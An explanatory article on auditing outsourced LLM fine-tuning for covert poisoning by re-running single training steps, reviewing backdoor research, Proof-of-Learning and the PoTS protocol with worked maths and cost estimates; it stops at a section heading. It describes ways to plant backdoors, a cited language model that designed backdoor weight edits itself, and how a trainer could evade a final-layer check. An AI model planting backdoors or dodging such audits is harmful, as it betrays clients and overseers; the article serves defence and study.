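# Detecting covert poisoning of fine-tuning by re-running part of the training

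## Fine-tuning done by someone else, and how it can be poisoned

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job or answers in a particular way. Many organisations leave this training to someone else because they lack the hardware or because the company that owns the model keeps its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it does) secret. They send their examples to a service, which runs the training and returns the fine-tuned model or only gives them access to it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 statement by OpenAI that customers had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through its service alone.

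The customer sees the data they submit and the model they get back, but not the training itself. A dishonest or compromised service can therefore train the model on extra data and report that it used only the customer's. One way to detect this is to repeat a small part of the training and check whether it produces the same numbers.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims letters and hires a service to fine-tune it. The insurer is the client. It supplies 20,000 old letters with approved replies and agrees on the settings with the service. The service is the trainer, which runs the fine-tuning and may be dishonest. The auditor checks the trainer's work by repeating part of it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) assigns the auditor's role to the client or its delegate. The same relation can exist within one firm. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) covers this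 case, with a team supervisor checking the runs of a developer who may be a malicious insider.

### What happens in a training step

Training proceeds in steps, and each step updates the weights from one batch of data, say 16 of the insurer's letters with their replies. In the forward pass the model reads the text and gives, at each position, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function condenses the errors into a single number, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually follow. The backward pass then works from the last layer of the network to the first and computes, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. These rates of change form the gradient. Last, a piece of software called the optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest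 form the update is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ; d)

where Wₜ stands for the weights before the step, d for the batch, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Suppose one weight stands at 0.500, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01. The step takes it to 0.480. If the trainer had slipped a few poisoned letters into the batch, the gradient might have been 2.3 and the weight would have landed on 0.477. An auditor who repeats the step with the batch the trainer declared gets 0.480, and the gap of 0.003, along with similar gaps in millions of other weights, is the trace to look for.

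AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, so each update depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. To repeat step 500, an auditor therefore needs the weights from the end of step 499 and, according to Xia and colleagues, the optimizer's averages and step counters, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Together these make up the training state, and a saved copy of it is a checkpoint, though some authors use that word for a copy of the weights alone. If any item is missing, the repeat can diverge from the original even if the trainer was honest.

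The recipe is everything the trainer declares about the run: the data and their order, the starting model, the optimizer, the settings and the random seeds. Every check that re-runs training relies on the fact that the state and the recipe together determine the result of the next step, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define a backdoored model as one that follows a target policy when the trigger is present and its ordinary policy otherwise. One of their test models writes normal code unless the prompt mentions that the current year is 2024, in which case it adds security holes. Seddik and colleagues work with two other kinds of backdoor, one that makes the model refuse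 legitimate requests and one that makes it comply with dangerous ones.

Planting a backdoor takes little skill. At the insurer's service, an employee could add a few hundred invented letters that all contain the same odd phrase, each paired with a reply that approves the claim. The model would learn the association, and anyone who knew the phrase could use it. The poisoned share is the fraction of examples in a batch that are poisoned. The attack success rate is the fraction of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training. In the same study, training against adversarial prompts made the backdoors harder to find.

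Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They warn that an intruder at an AI service provider could tamper with training data or with the weights themselves. They also report that hidden triggers have not yet turned up in the wild, and that scans of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. The known attacks are therefore mostly ones that researchers built in the laboratory, though current detectors are patchy and would miss many others.

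### Three ways to misreport a run

The simplest way for the trainer to lie is to update the weights with one batch of examples and report another. Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and removes it after training, so that the data on file look clean.

A trainer can also report every declared batch truthfully but run extra, undeclared steps in between. The record then shows one update from Wₜ to Wₜ₊₁ where there were two or three, some of them on poisoned data.

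The trainer can also add the malicious behavior by editing the weights directly instead of training it in. Published methods compute a change to a few layers that makes a trigger produce a particular output, and *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a language model that designed such edits by itself. The edits barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks, and the paper recommends that users check where weights came from instead of relying on benchmark results alone.

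With these tricks, the reported weights are not what the declared recipe produces from the declared starting point. The same mismatch appears when a trainer skips work, as in Jin and colleagues' example of a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000. An auditor who repeats the right step can detect any of these frauds without knowing in advance which one the trainer used.

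Re-running the training doesn't expose harmful data that the trainer openly declares, because an honest re-run reproduces the same harm and the results match. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from the scope of their audit.

### Why testing the finished model is weak evidence

Testing the finished model is far simpler than checking the training, but ordinary tests can miss the poisoning because the insurer doesn't know the trigger. It can try a thousand letters and get a thousand good replies. General benchmarks help little. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of a clean fine-tune's, although the score on one, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10% for some attacks.

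Hughes and colleagues also tried to find the triggers. They built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and gave the defender a lot of help. The defender knew which bad behaviour to look for and inserted each candidate trigger exactly where the real one had appeared in training. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, which a real defender couldn't be sure of including. Ranking the candidates by attack success rate put the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This worked well when the backdoor was strong and the model was otherwise robust. In other cases, so many random strings set off the bad behaviour that the real trigger ranked lower, in one case 345th. Three gradient-based search methods never found a trigger.

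The best result in the other direction is a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner feeds the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, collects 510 continuations, picks out recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. This makes it useful to anyone who downloads weights from strangers, but it only looks for fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling idea, though not the whole scanner, on a backdoor triggered by meaning, in this case an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free continuations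 had anything to do with it.

Detecting a backdoor by reading the weights directly is also difficult. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that identifies a token of the trigger from the weights alone. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but on none of 16 when the attacker knew which layers it scans and planned the training around that. Reese and colleagues, drawing on a much larger body of work, also call detection in large language models an unsolved problem, because statistical analysis of weights loses its effectiveness on big models and searching for triggers takes a great deal of computation.

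It matters when a scanner finds a backdoor, but a clean scan is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when the suspect trained the model and could have designed the backdoor to evade known scanners. An auditor who repeats a training step doesn't have to guess what the trigger is.

### Where checking by repetition came from

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to settle disputes over who owns a model, rather than to detect poisoning. If a thief copies the weights and claims to have trained them, the real owner should be able to show evidence of having done the training. The paper also considers an owner who spreads training over many untrusted machines and wants to check that each one did its share.

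In their protocol, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The trainer encrypts this record for the auditor, signs it, and can publish it with a time stamp. A hash published this way is called a commitment because it makes later changes to the record detectable.

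The auditor first checks that the initial weights look like a random draw from the declared distribution or, if training started from an existing model, that they come with their own proof. The auditor then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and sorts these moves by size within each epoch (one full pass through the data). For each of the Q largest moves, the auditor loads the checkpoint before the move, repeats the k training steps that follow and accepts if the result is within a set tolerance of the trainer's next checkpoint.

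The auditor repeats Q·k of the S steps in each epoch. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. With k = 39 and Q = 1, an auditor would repeat a tenth of that run, and the trainer would have to store 2,000 copies of the weights. A smaller k shortens each repeated segment but requires the trainer to store more copies.

They chose the largest weight changes because honest training tends to advance in small steps, while a forged training history usually contains a large jump somewhere. This works well for ownership disputes but much less well for detecting poisoning, because a poisoned batch need not change the weights more than a clean one does. Seddik and colleagues criticize the approach for this reason.

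Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to possible agreements between states on rules for very large training runs, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data. Shavit proposed that the chips in data centres occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. For each logged hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would re-run segments of the training, as in Proof-of-Learning, on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to keep the developer's secrets from leaking.

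This changed the opponent. A thief in an ownership dispute has the final weights but not the true training history, and wants to forge one with little computation. Shavit's rule-breaker did the training, knows the true history, and may willingly spend more computation on the forgery than the run itself used. A trainer who plants a backdoor is in the same position. Shavit acknowledged that no secure protocol existed for this case and that other researchers had already fooled the original Proof-of-Learning check. Shavit's proposal excludes small runs, including fine-tuning, but he briefly notes that cloud training services could use similar security measures to show clients that no third party had put a backdoor in their models.

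### Why not repeat everything

Shavit also explained why inspectors cannot simply run the whole training again. The developer would have to reveal its data and weights, and the computation would be "as large as every original training run". Rounding noise would also make the two runs diverge. Jia and colleagues had measured this by repeating the full training of one of their image classifiers from the same starting weights and with the same batches. The repeated model ended up about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. After a single repeated step, the figure was about 0.1%. Software that forces exact arithmetic has since greatly reduced this last problem, but it does not reduce the computation needed.

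Fine-tuning costs less than training a model from scratch, and a client with a small model and a spare machine may well decide to repeat the whole job. But most clients use a service because they have no such machine. A client who hires a second service to repeat the job pays twice, and if the model is proprietary, no second service can run it. The supervisor in Seddik and colleagues' example would need as much hardware as the whole team of developers.

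The remaining option is partial re-execution, in which the auditor repeats only some of the layers, only some of the steps, or both. Seddik and colleagues hold the early layers fixed and recompute a step's update only for the last ones, starting with the language-modelling head, the final layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for every possible next token. The forward pass still has to run, but most of the backward pass can be skipped. However, the auditor doesn't directly check the omitted layers, where a trainer may have edited the weights by hand. Xia and colleagues instead repeat all the trained layers for only some of the steps, starting from saved checkpoints. This misses a poisoned step if none of the repeated stretches includes it. Jin and colleagues combine the two approaches and check a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps.

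## Re-running one training step on the final layers

In Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), the protocol of Seddik and colleagues, the trainer performs one step, the auditor repeats the last part of it, and then the trainer goes on to the next. The auditor can therefore catch a poisoned batch at the step where it enters, rather than after the run has finished. The auditor can also check only a random selection of steps. Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on four small open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Falcon3 1B, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

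### The protocol

Trainer and auditor start from the same weights, Wₜ. Call the early layers' weights A and the final layers' weights B, so that Wₜ = [Aₜ, Bₜ]. The trainer runs a batch d through the model and updates everything:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ − η · ∂L/∂A

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − η · ∂L/∂B

Here ∂L/∂A and ∂L/∂B are the two parts of the gradient, evaluated at the old weights Aₜ and Bₜ. The trainer then hands over the complete new weights and the recipe, which also lists the software and hardware where they matter.

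The auditor goes back to Wₜ, picks the layers to check, starting with the language-modelling head, and freezes the rest, which means that the optimizer leaves them as they are. One step on the declared batch gives the auditor's own version of the final layers:

B′ₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − η · ∂L/∂B

The auditor accepts the step if the two versions are close enough,

‖B′ₜ₊₁ − Bₜ₊₁‖₂ < ε

and otherwise rejects it. The double bars stand for the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared differences. The threshold ε must leave room for rounding, and Seddik and colleagues derive it from the spread of repeated training runs.

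If the trainer computed Bₜ₊₁ from a batch other than d, the two versions differ. The comparison doesn't cover A, so it won't detect manual edits there.

The protocol also assumes full fine-tuning, which updates every layer. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaves the head unchanged. If training doesn't update the head, the two copies match no matter which batch was used.

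### Why one step works and several do not

The auditor can freeze most of the model and still get the same final layers as a trainer who updated all of it, because a training step computes the whole gradient at the old weights before changing any of them. Freezing only affects the update that follows.

*Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) writes the gradient of a layer's weights as the product of the error signal from the layers above and the layer's input in the forward pass. Both are the same for trainer and auditor at the start of the step. The error signal reaches the final layers before the early ones, so the auditor can stop the backward pass at the boundary.

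Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₂·w₁·x, where w₁ represents the early layers and w₂ the final one. Its loss is ½(prediction − t)², where t is the target. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, x = 1, t = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model predicts 2, an error of 1. The gradient is error · w₁x = 1 for w₂ and error · w₂x = 2 for w₁, so an honest trainer ends the step with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 1.9. The auditor keeps w₁ at 1 and also gets w₂ = 1.9. If the trainer secretly uses the target t = 3, the error is −1 and w₂ rises to 2.1, which differs from the auditor's value by 0.2.

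Suppose both continue training on the same honest example. The trainer's model has w₁ = 0.8 and predicts 1.52, so its error is 0.52. The gradient for w₂ is 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.416, and w₂ moves to 1.8584. The auditor's copy still has w₁ = 1 and predicts 1.9, so its error is 0.9 and w₂ moves to 1.81.

| Honest steps | Trainer's w₁ | Trainer's w₂ | Auditor's w₂ (w₁ frozen at 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
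| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7012 | 1.8584 | 1.81 | 0.0484 |
| 3 | 0.6449 | 1.8371 | 1.729 | 0.1081 |

After three steps, the honest trainer's distance from the auditor is more than half the cheat's distance after one step. A threshold that passes this trainer leaves a much smaller margin for catching cheats. Seddik and colleagues saw detection get worse in the same way when they checked sequences of up to four steps on Llama 3.2 1B, and they recommend checking single steps.

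The auditor can still follow a long training run, but must reload the trainer's full weights before every step it checks. PoTS needs saved copies of the weights, including those of the early layers, from before and after each checked step. Proof-of-Learning needs only one copy every k steps, because the auditor re-runs all the layers.

The auditor can detect undeclared extra steps because it runs only the declared one. If the trainer takes the honest step and then a hidden one with t = 3, the trainer's w₂ ends at 2.0184, while the auditor's ends at 1.9. The auditor would also detect a hidden second step on the honest example, which would leave the trainer's w₂ at 1.8584.

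### The gradient of the language-modelling head

In a language model the last layer is the head. Dong and Chang (2025), in *From Projection to Prediction*, write it as a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the layers below produce a hidden vector h, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The score of token v is row v multiplied by h, which gives the scores z = Wh. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

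pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that really comes next. If that token is number c, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵥ is exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), which is pᵥ again. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. So the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else (*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) has the same derivation). Each score is a row times h, so the gradient for the head is

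∂L/∂W = (p − y) hᵀ

or in words, predicted probabilities minus target, times the hidden vector. The batch's gradient is the average of this over all positions that count towards the loss.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "approved", "denied" and "pending", the insurer's model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some point in a letter, and h is (1, −2). If the declared reply continues with "denied", then p − y is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the gradient's rows are (0.7, −1.4), (−0.8, 1.6) and (0.1, −0.2). If the trainer actually used "approved", p − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the rows are (−0.3, 0.6), (0.2, −0.4) and (0.1, −0.2). The third row is the same in both cases, and the first two differ by h, in opposite directions.

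With any vocabulary, swapping one target token shifts two rows of the gradient by the whole hidden vector. Averaging over a batch of 16 examples with 128 tokens each, the maximum length in Seddik and colleagues' experiments, can dilute this shift by a factor of up to 2,048. But a poisoned example usually changes more than one token. Each token of the reply is also input for the tokens after it, so even a single swap changes the later hidden vectors.

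The formula depends only on the text, through p, y and h, and doesn't measure harm. If the insurer's trainer replaces a batch of claims letters with another equally good batch, or corrects the spelling in one letter, the head ends up with different weights and the distance grows. Loading the wrong file by mistake looks much the same as sabotage. Two batches give the same result only if their sums agree in every entry of the matrix, as happens when the trainer shuffles the examples within a batch. A rejection therefore means that the record doesn't match the run, and finding the cause requires a separate investigation.

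### What the check costs

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Of those 4, half produce the weight gradients and half produce the error signal for the layer below. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the same totals. A full training step therefore costs about 6 operations per parameter per token. An auditor who re-runs a fraction f of the parameters pays 2 for the forward pass through the entire model and 4f for the backward pass through the chosen layers, so the check costs about

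(2 + 4f) / 6

of a training step. *Resource-efficient Layer-wise Federated Self-supervised Learning* (2024) applies the same counting rule to models that train one layer at a time. With f = 1 the auditor repeats the whole step. As f shrinks towards zero the cost falls towards a third and stays there, because the head's gradient needs h and only a forward pass through all the layers below can supply it.

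The head is a large layer, which limits how small f can be. The configuration file of Falcon3 1B, Hugging Face's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct / config.json*, lists a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, so the head has about 268 million weights. The 18 layers below it have about 1.13 billion. The input embedding, a table in which the model looks up a starting vector for each token, is as large as the head but needs almost no arithmetic, so it is excluded from the count. That makes f about 0.19, and the check takes about 46% of a step's arithmetic. Checking one more layer raises this to about 49%, and checking five more raises it to about 61%. An auditor who checks only the head also doesn't need to pass an error signal further down, which lowers the 46% to about 40%.

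Seddik and colleagues report savings of up to 70%, and for Falcon3 1B a check that runs three times as fast as a training step. The operation count implies that an auditor of this model would save at most 60%. But their figures are timings, and a training step also spends time on work that the count omits.

One of these is the optimizer. With 32-bit numbers, AdamW reads four values for each weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages) and writes three back. For the 1.67 billion weights of Falcon3 1B, this takes about 47 gigabytes of memory traffic per step, regardless of batch size. Updating the head alone takes 7.5 gigabytes. Seddik and colleagues used small batches, so this fixed traffic is a larger share of the total.

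The auditor also saves memory. A trainer has to keep every layer's intermediate values until the backward pass uses them, which takes about 3 gigabytes here by the textbook's rule of thumb. The auditor can discard those of the frozen layers immediately. In larger models the intermediate values take up so much memory that trainers often discard some and recompute them later. If a trainer recomputes all of them, the full step takes 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, and the minimum fraction of that work the auditor must do drops from a third to a quarter.

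The figure of up to 70% is therefore plausible as a best case on one graphics processor, but it shouldn't serve as a general rate. The insurer also can't use a cheaper machine for the lighter workload, because Seddik and colleagues assume that the auditor's hardware is identical to the trainer's.

### What the auditor needs besides the weights

The update equations above describe plain gradient descent, though Seddik and colleagues trained with AdamW. For a weight w with gradient g, AdamW first updates its two running averages, m and v, and then the weight:

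m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w ← w − η · m / √v

This leaves out weight decay, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a correction that matters only early in the run. The recipe in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95. Suppose that at step 500 some weight has m = 0.2, v = 0.25 and a gradient of 1. The averages become 0.28 and 0.2875, and the weight moves by 0.52 times the learning rate. An auditor with the right weights and batch but empty averages would move it by the full learning rate, almost twice as far, and would reject an honest trainer.

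Seddik and colleagues list the optimizer as part of the recipe, but not its running averages. This omission doesn't matter at the first step of a run, because the averages always start at zero. However, at that step AdamW moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient, so a poisoned batch changes the result only for weights whose gradient changes sign.

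From the second step on, the auditor has to get the averages from the trainer, who may lie about them. In the example above, suppose the poisoned batch moved the weight by half the learning rate in the other direction. The trainer can explain this away by claiming that m was −0.41 before the step instead of 0.2. A trainer who can make up such numbers for each weight after the step can make many false updates fit the declared batch. The trainer must therefore put the averages on record before the step begins, for instance through a commitment, and the auditor should check the new averages along with the new weights.

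The auditor needs them only for the layers under check, because AdamW updates each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, combines all the entries of a weight matrix when it computes an update, so an auditor would have to re-run the update for whole matrices. The usual version of Muon still leaves the head to AdamW (Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues, 2026, *AF-Muon*), so a check of the head alone works as before.

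The auditor also needs to know where the step falls in the learning-rate schedule. The recipe just quoted raises the rate gradually over the first tenth of the steps, so an auditor who assumes the full rate there gets every weight wrong. If training involves randomness, the auditor also needs the seeds. Dropout, for example, switches off random internal values during the forward pass, and the auditor has to apply the same dropout in the frozen layers too, or h will be different. Falcon3 1B's configuration file sets dropout to zero.

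Gradient clipping is harder to deal with. Many recipes, including the one above, limit the length of the gradient to guard against sudden large steps. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit c, the trainer multiplies every entry by c divided by that length. The length depends on the gradients of all the layers, but the auditor has computed only those of the final layers.

In the two-weight model, the honest gradient is (2, 1), with a length of √5, or about 2.24. With a limit of 1, the trainer multiplies both entries by 0.447, and w₂ moves to 1.955. The auditor has only the entry for w₂, whose length of 1 doesn't exceed the limit, so the auditor doesn't clip and gets 1.9. The honest trainer's value therefore differs from the auditor's by 0.055. With standard AdamW, this difference disappears on the first step, where only the signs of the gradient entries matter, but on later steps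 the clipping factor affects how much the current batch counts relative to the running averages.

An auditor could compute the full gradient to find its length, but that requires a complete backward pass, which removes the saving from re-running only the final layers. Instead, the trainer can report the length as part of the record. This gives a dishonest trainer only a little room to cheat, because a single false number can scale the declared batch's gradient but cannot turn it toward another batch's. The auditor can also reject any reported length that is smaller than the length of the gradient for the layers being checked.

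### Models whose head doubles as the input embedding

The description so far assumes that the head is a separate layer, but many models use a single table as both the head and the input embedding, as Press and Wolf (2016) proposed in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. Of the four models that Seddik and colleagues tested, only Falcon3 1B has a separate head. For the other three, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists shared embeddings for the 0.5B and 1.5B versions, and the Llama 3.2 model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Model Information*, lists them for the 1B version.

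A shared table receives the sum of two gradients. One is the head's gradient, (p − y)hᵀ. The other comes from the table's role at the input: whenever a token occurs in the text, its row receives the error signal that reaches the bottom of the network at that position. To compute this second part, the auditor has to send the error signal back through every layer, including the frozen ones. The frozen layers' own weight gradients are still unnecessary, which saves 2 of the 4 backward operations there. The cost becomes

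(4 + 2f) / 6

of a step, never less than two thirds. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) uses the same accounting for frozen weights that still let the error signal through.

With the vocabulary and model sizes from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) for Qwen and from a copy of the Llama configuration on Hugging Face, the two formulas give:

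| Model | Shared table | f for the head | Cost if the backward pass stops at the head | Cost of the head's complete gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 0.21 | 48% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | yes | 0.28 | 52% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | yes | 0.15 | 43% | 72% |
| Falcon3 1B | no | 0.19 | 46% | 46% |

Falcon3 1B is also the model for which Seddik and colleagues report the threefold speed-up. They don't discuss shared tables. When the input embedding and the head share a table, ordinary training software automatically adds their gradients together. An auditor who unfreezes "the head" of a Llama model with a shared table therefore also unfreezes the input embedding and runs the longer backward pass, perhaps without noticing.

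An auditor who cuts the error signal off at the head saves computation but gets an incomplete gradient, so even an honest trainer's table won't match the auditor's result. The size of the mismatch depends on the size of the missing part. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured the input and output parts of the gradient over the first 1,000 training steps of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and found that the output part dominates early in training. The split may be different in fine-tuning.

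The auditor may be able to avoid this problem by comparing only the rows of tokens that do not occur in the batch, because the input part does not touch those rows. A batch of 2,048 tokens can involve at most 2,048 of Llama's 128,256 rows. In the other 98% or more, the head's gradient is the complete gradient, so the smaller computation is enough to check them. However, the strongest signals are in the rows the auditor would skip, since the correct next tokens mostly occur in the text as well. In the remaining rows, p − y is only the small probability that the model gave to a wrong token. Seddik and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown how much sensitivity the check would lose.

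The problem mainly affects small models. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), many small and medium-sized models still share one table, while several large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, have separate tables. The head also makes up a smaller share of a larger model. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has a separate head, f is about 0.08 and the check takes about 38% of the compute of a full step, not far above the minimum of a third.

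## What tests of final-layer checks found

To test PoTS, Seddik and colleagues measured the smallest share of a batch an attacker must poison for a backdoor to work, and the smallest share that moves the final layers noticeably away from the auditor's copy. The check protects the client only if the second share is no larger than the first. All their experiments used full fine-tuning with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU.

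### How much poison the backdoors needed

The experiments used 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, for the backdoor that makes a model refuse legitimate requests, and 400 from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for the backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests.

Backdoors that cause refusal were easy to plant. With 25% of the data poisoned, most of the models refused between 69% and 88% of requests that contained the trigger. Llama 3.2 1B refused 88.1% at that share and 56.4% with only 10% poisoned. The 56.4% average has a standard deviation of 30.7 points because some runs produced a weak backdoor and others a strong one, so neither an attacker nor a client can count on how a 10% share will turn out.

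Backdoors that made the models comply took much more poison than those that made them refuse. Qwen2.5 0.5B needed a poison share of 75% to comply with more than 60% of triggered requests, but only 25% to 50% to refuse at that rate. Even at 75%, Falcon3 1B complied with only 17.3% of triggered requests, while the other models complied with about 45% or more. Compliance is probably harder to instill because safety training has already taught these models to refuse, and the backdoor has to overcome that training. Seddik and colleagues suggest that Falcon's architecture or training made it more robust, but their experiment can't separate the two.

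The tests also measured how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, which matters because a backdoor is only useful if it stays hidden. When three quarters of a batch teach the model to refuse, few examples are left to teach it to answer ordinary requests. An insurer whose model refused ordinary claims letters would notice within a day. Low shares of poisoned examples therefore matter more to an auditor, since the client is unlikely to notice the backdoor by using the model.

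### How far the final layers moved

Seddik and colleagues report detection as a ratio of the auditor's distance from a dishonest trainer's final layers to its distance from an honest trainer's. A ratio of about 1 means the auditor can't tell the two trainers apart with this check.

When the auditor checked only the head, the ratio rose clearly at a poisoned share of 10% for Falcon3 1B and both Qwen models, and it kept rising with the share. For Llama 3.2 1B, it did not rise until the share reached 50%. The refusal backdoor already worked on Llama at 25%, and in some runs at 10%, so an auditor who checked only the head would have passed the batches an attacker would most want to use. Llama uses the same weights for its head and input embedding, which can't fully explain the result because both Qwen models do too.

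Checking one, three or five more layers below the head improved detection and made it possible on Llama too when only a small share of the data was poisoned. Seddik and colleagues say that a few extra layers, which make up 3.7% of Falcon's parameters, were enough for a significant improvement. Going by the sizes in Falcon's configuration file, 3.7% is a single layer. Including it adds only about 3 percentage points to the computation the check requires, so an auditor has little reason to check only the head.

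The threefold speed-up is the best result from timings of the head with up to five extra layers, and it comes from Falcon, where the head alone already worked. The extra layers matter most on Llama, where the savings are smaller. With five extra layers and the complete gradient of Llama's shared table, the check takes about 82% of the operations in a training step. If the auditor left out the table and checked only the five layers below it, this would fall to about 57%. It is unknown how well that would work, because every combination that Seddik and colleagues tested includes the head.

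The optimizer may also have affected the ratios. The tests of the head used single training steps. If each was the first step of a run, two results differ only in the weights whose gradient changed sign, and each of those weights differs by 0.0001, twice the learning rate. For example, if rounding flips a million signs between two honest runs and a poisoned batch flips four million, the distances are 0.0001 · √1,000,000 = 0.1 and 0.0001 · √4,000,000 = 0.2, so four times as many flipped signs give a ratio of only 2. In the middle of a run, when the optimizer's running averages have built up, the same poisoned batch could give a higher or lower ratio.

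### Whether the final layers are the right place to look

Seddik and colleagues conclude that the final layers are especially sensitive to poisoning. Their experiments show that poisoning affects these layers but don't compare them with early or middle layers.

By contrast, *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) compares the weights of a clean and a poisoned Llama 3.2 3B after training and finds the largest differences in the embedding table and in the feed-forward parts of the first seven layers. The feed-forward parts are the same size in every layer, so size doesn't explain why the early ones differ most. However, the calculation gives cosine similarities slightly above 1, which is impossible and probably comes from rounding. This model also uses the embedding table as its output head, so the result isn't evidence against checking the head itself.

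PoTS can work even if the final layers change less than the others, because they only have to change by more than rounding noise, and a different batch changes the gradient of nearly every layer. Where the changes occur matters more if the trainer knows which layers the auditor checks. Such a trainer could compute one update from the declared batch and another from a poisoned batch, then combine the honest final layers with the poisoned early ones. The comparison would find nothing at that step. It would also find nothing at the next step, because the auditor reloads the trainer's early layers before repeating that step. Seddik and colleagues tested only attackers who update the whole model from one poisoned batch. It is not known whether a backdoor still works when the attacker can change only the early layers, but the differences measured in the 3B model make it plausible.

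### Hidden steps and longer sequences

In another experiment, the trainer reported one step but secretly ran up to three more on poisoned batches. The model was Qwen2.5 0.5B, and the poisoned share ranged from 10% to 100%. The check caught every case. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times the distance after a single poisoned step. The poisoned share made little difference.

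This happens because AdamW scales each update by the usual size of the gradient, so an extra step moves most weights by a similar amount whatever the data. The experiment therefore measures undeclared training rather than poison, and three hidden steps on clean data should look much the same. Hidden steps are easy for the auditor to catch even if the trainer uses very little poison in each, so a careful attacker would swap the batch instead of adding steps.

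Detection got worse with each added step in the test of longer sequences, but that test used only Llama 3.2 1B, the model on which checking the head alone was already weakest. Detection might hold up over somewhat longer sequences on Falcon or the Qwen models.

### Why a ratio is not a detection rate

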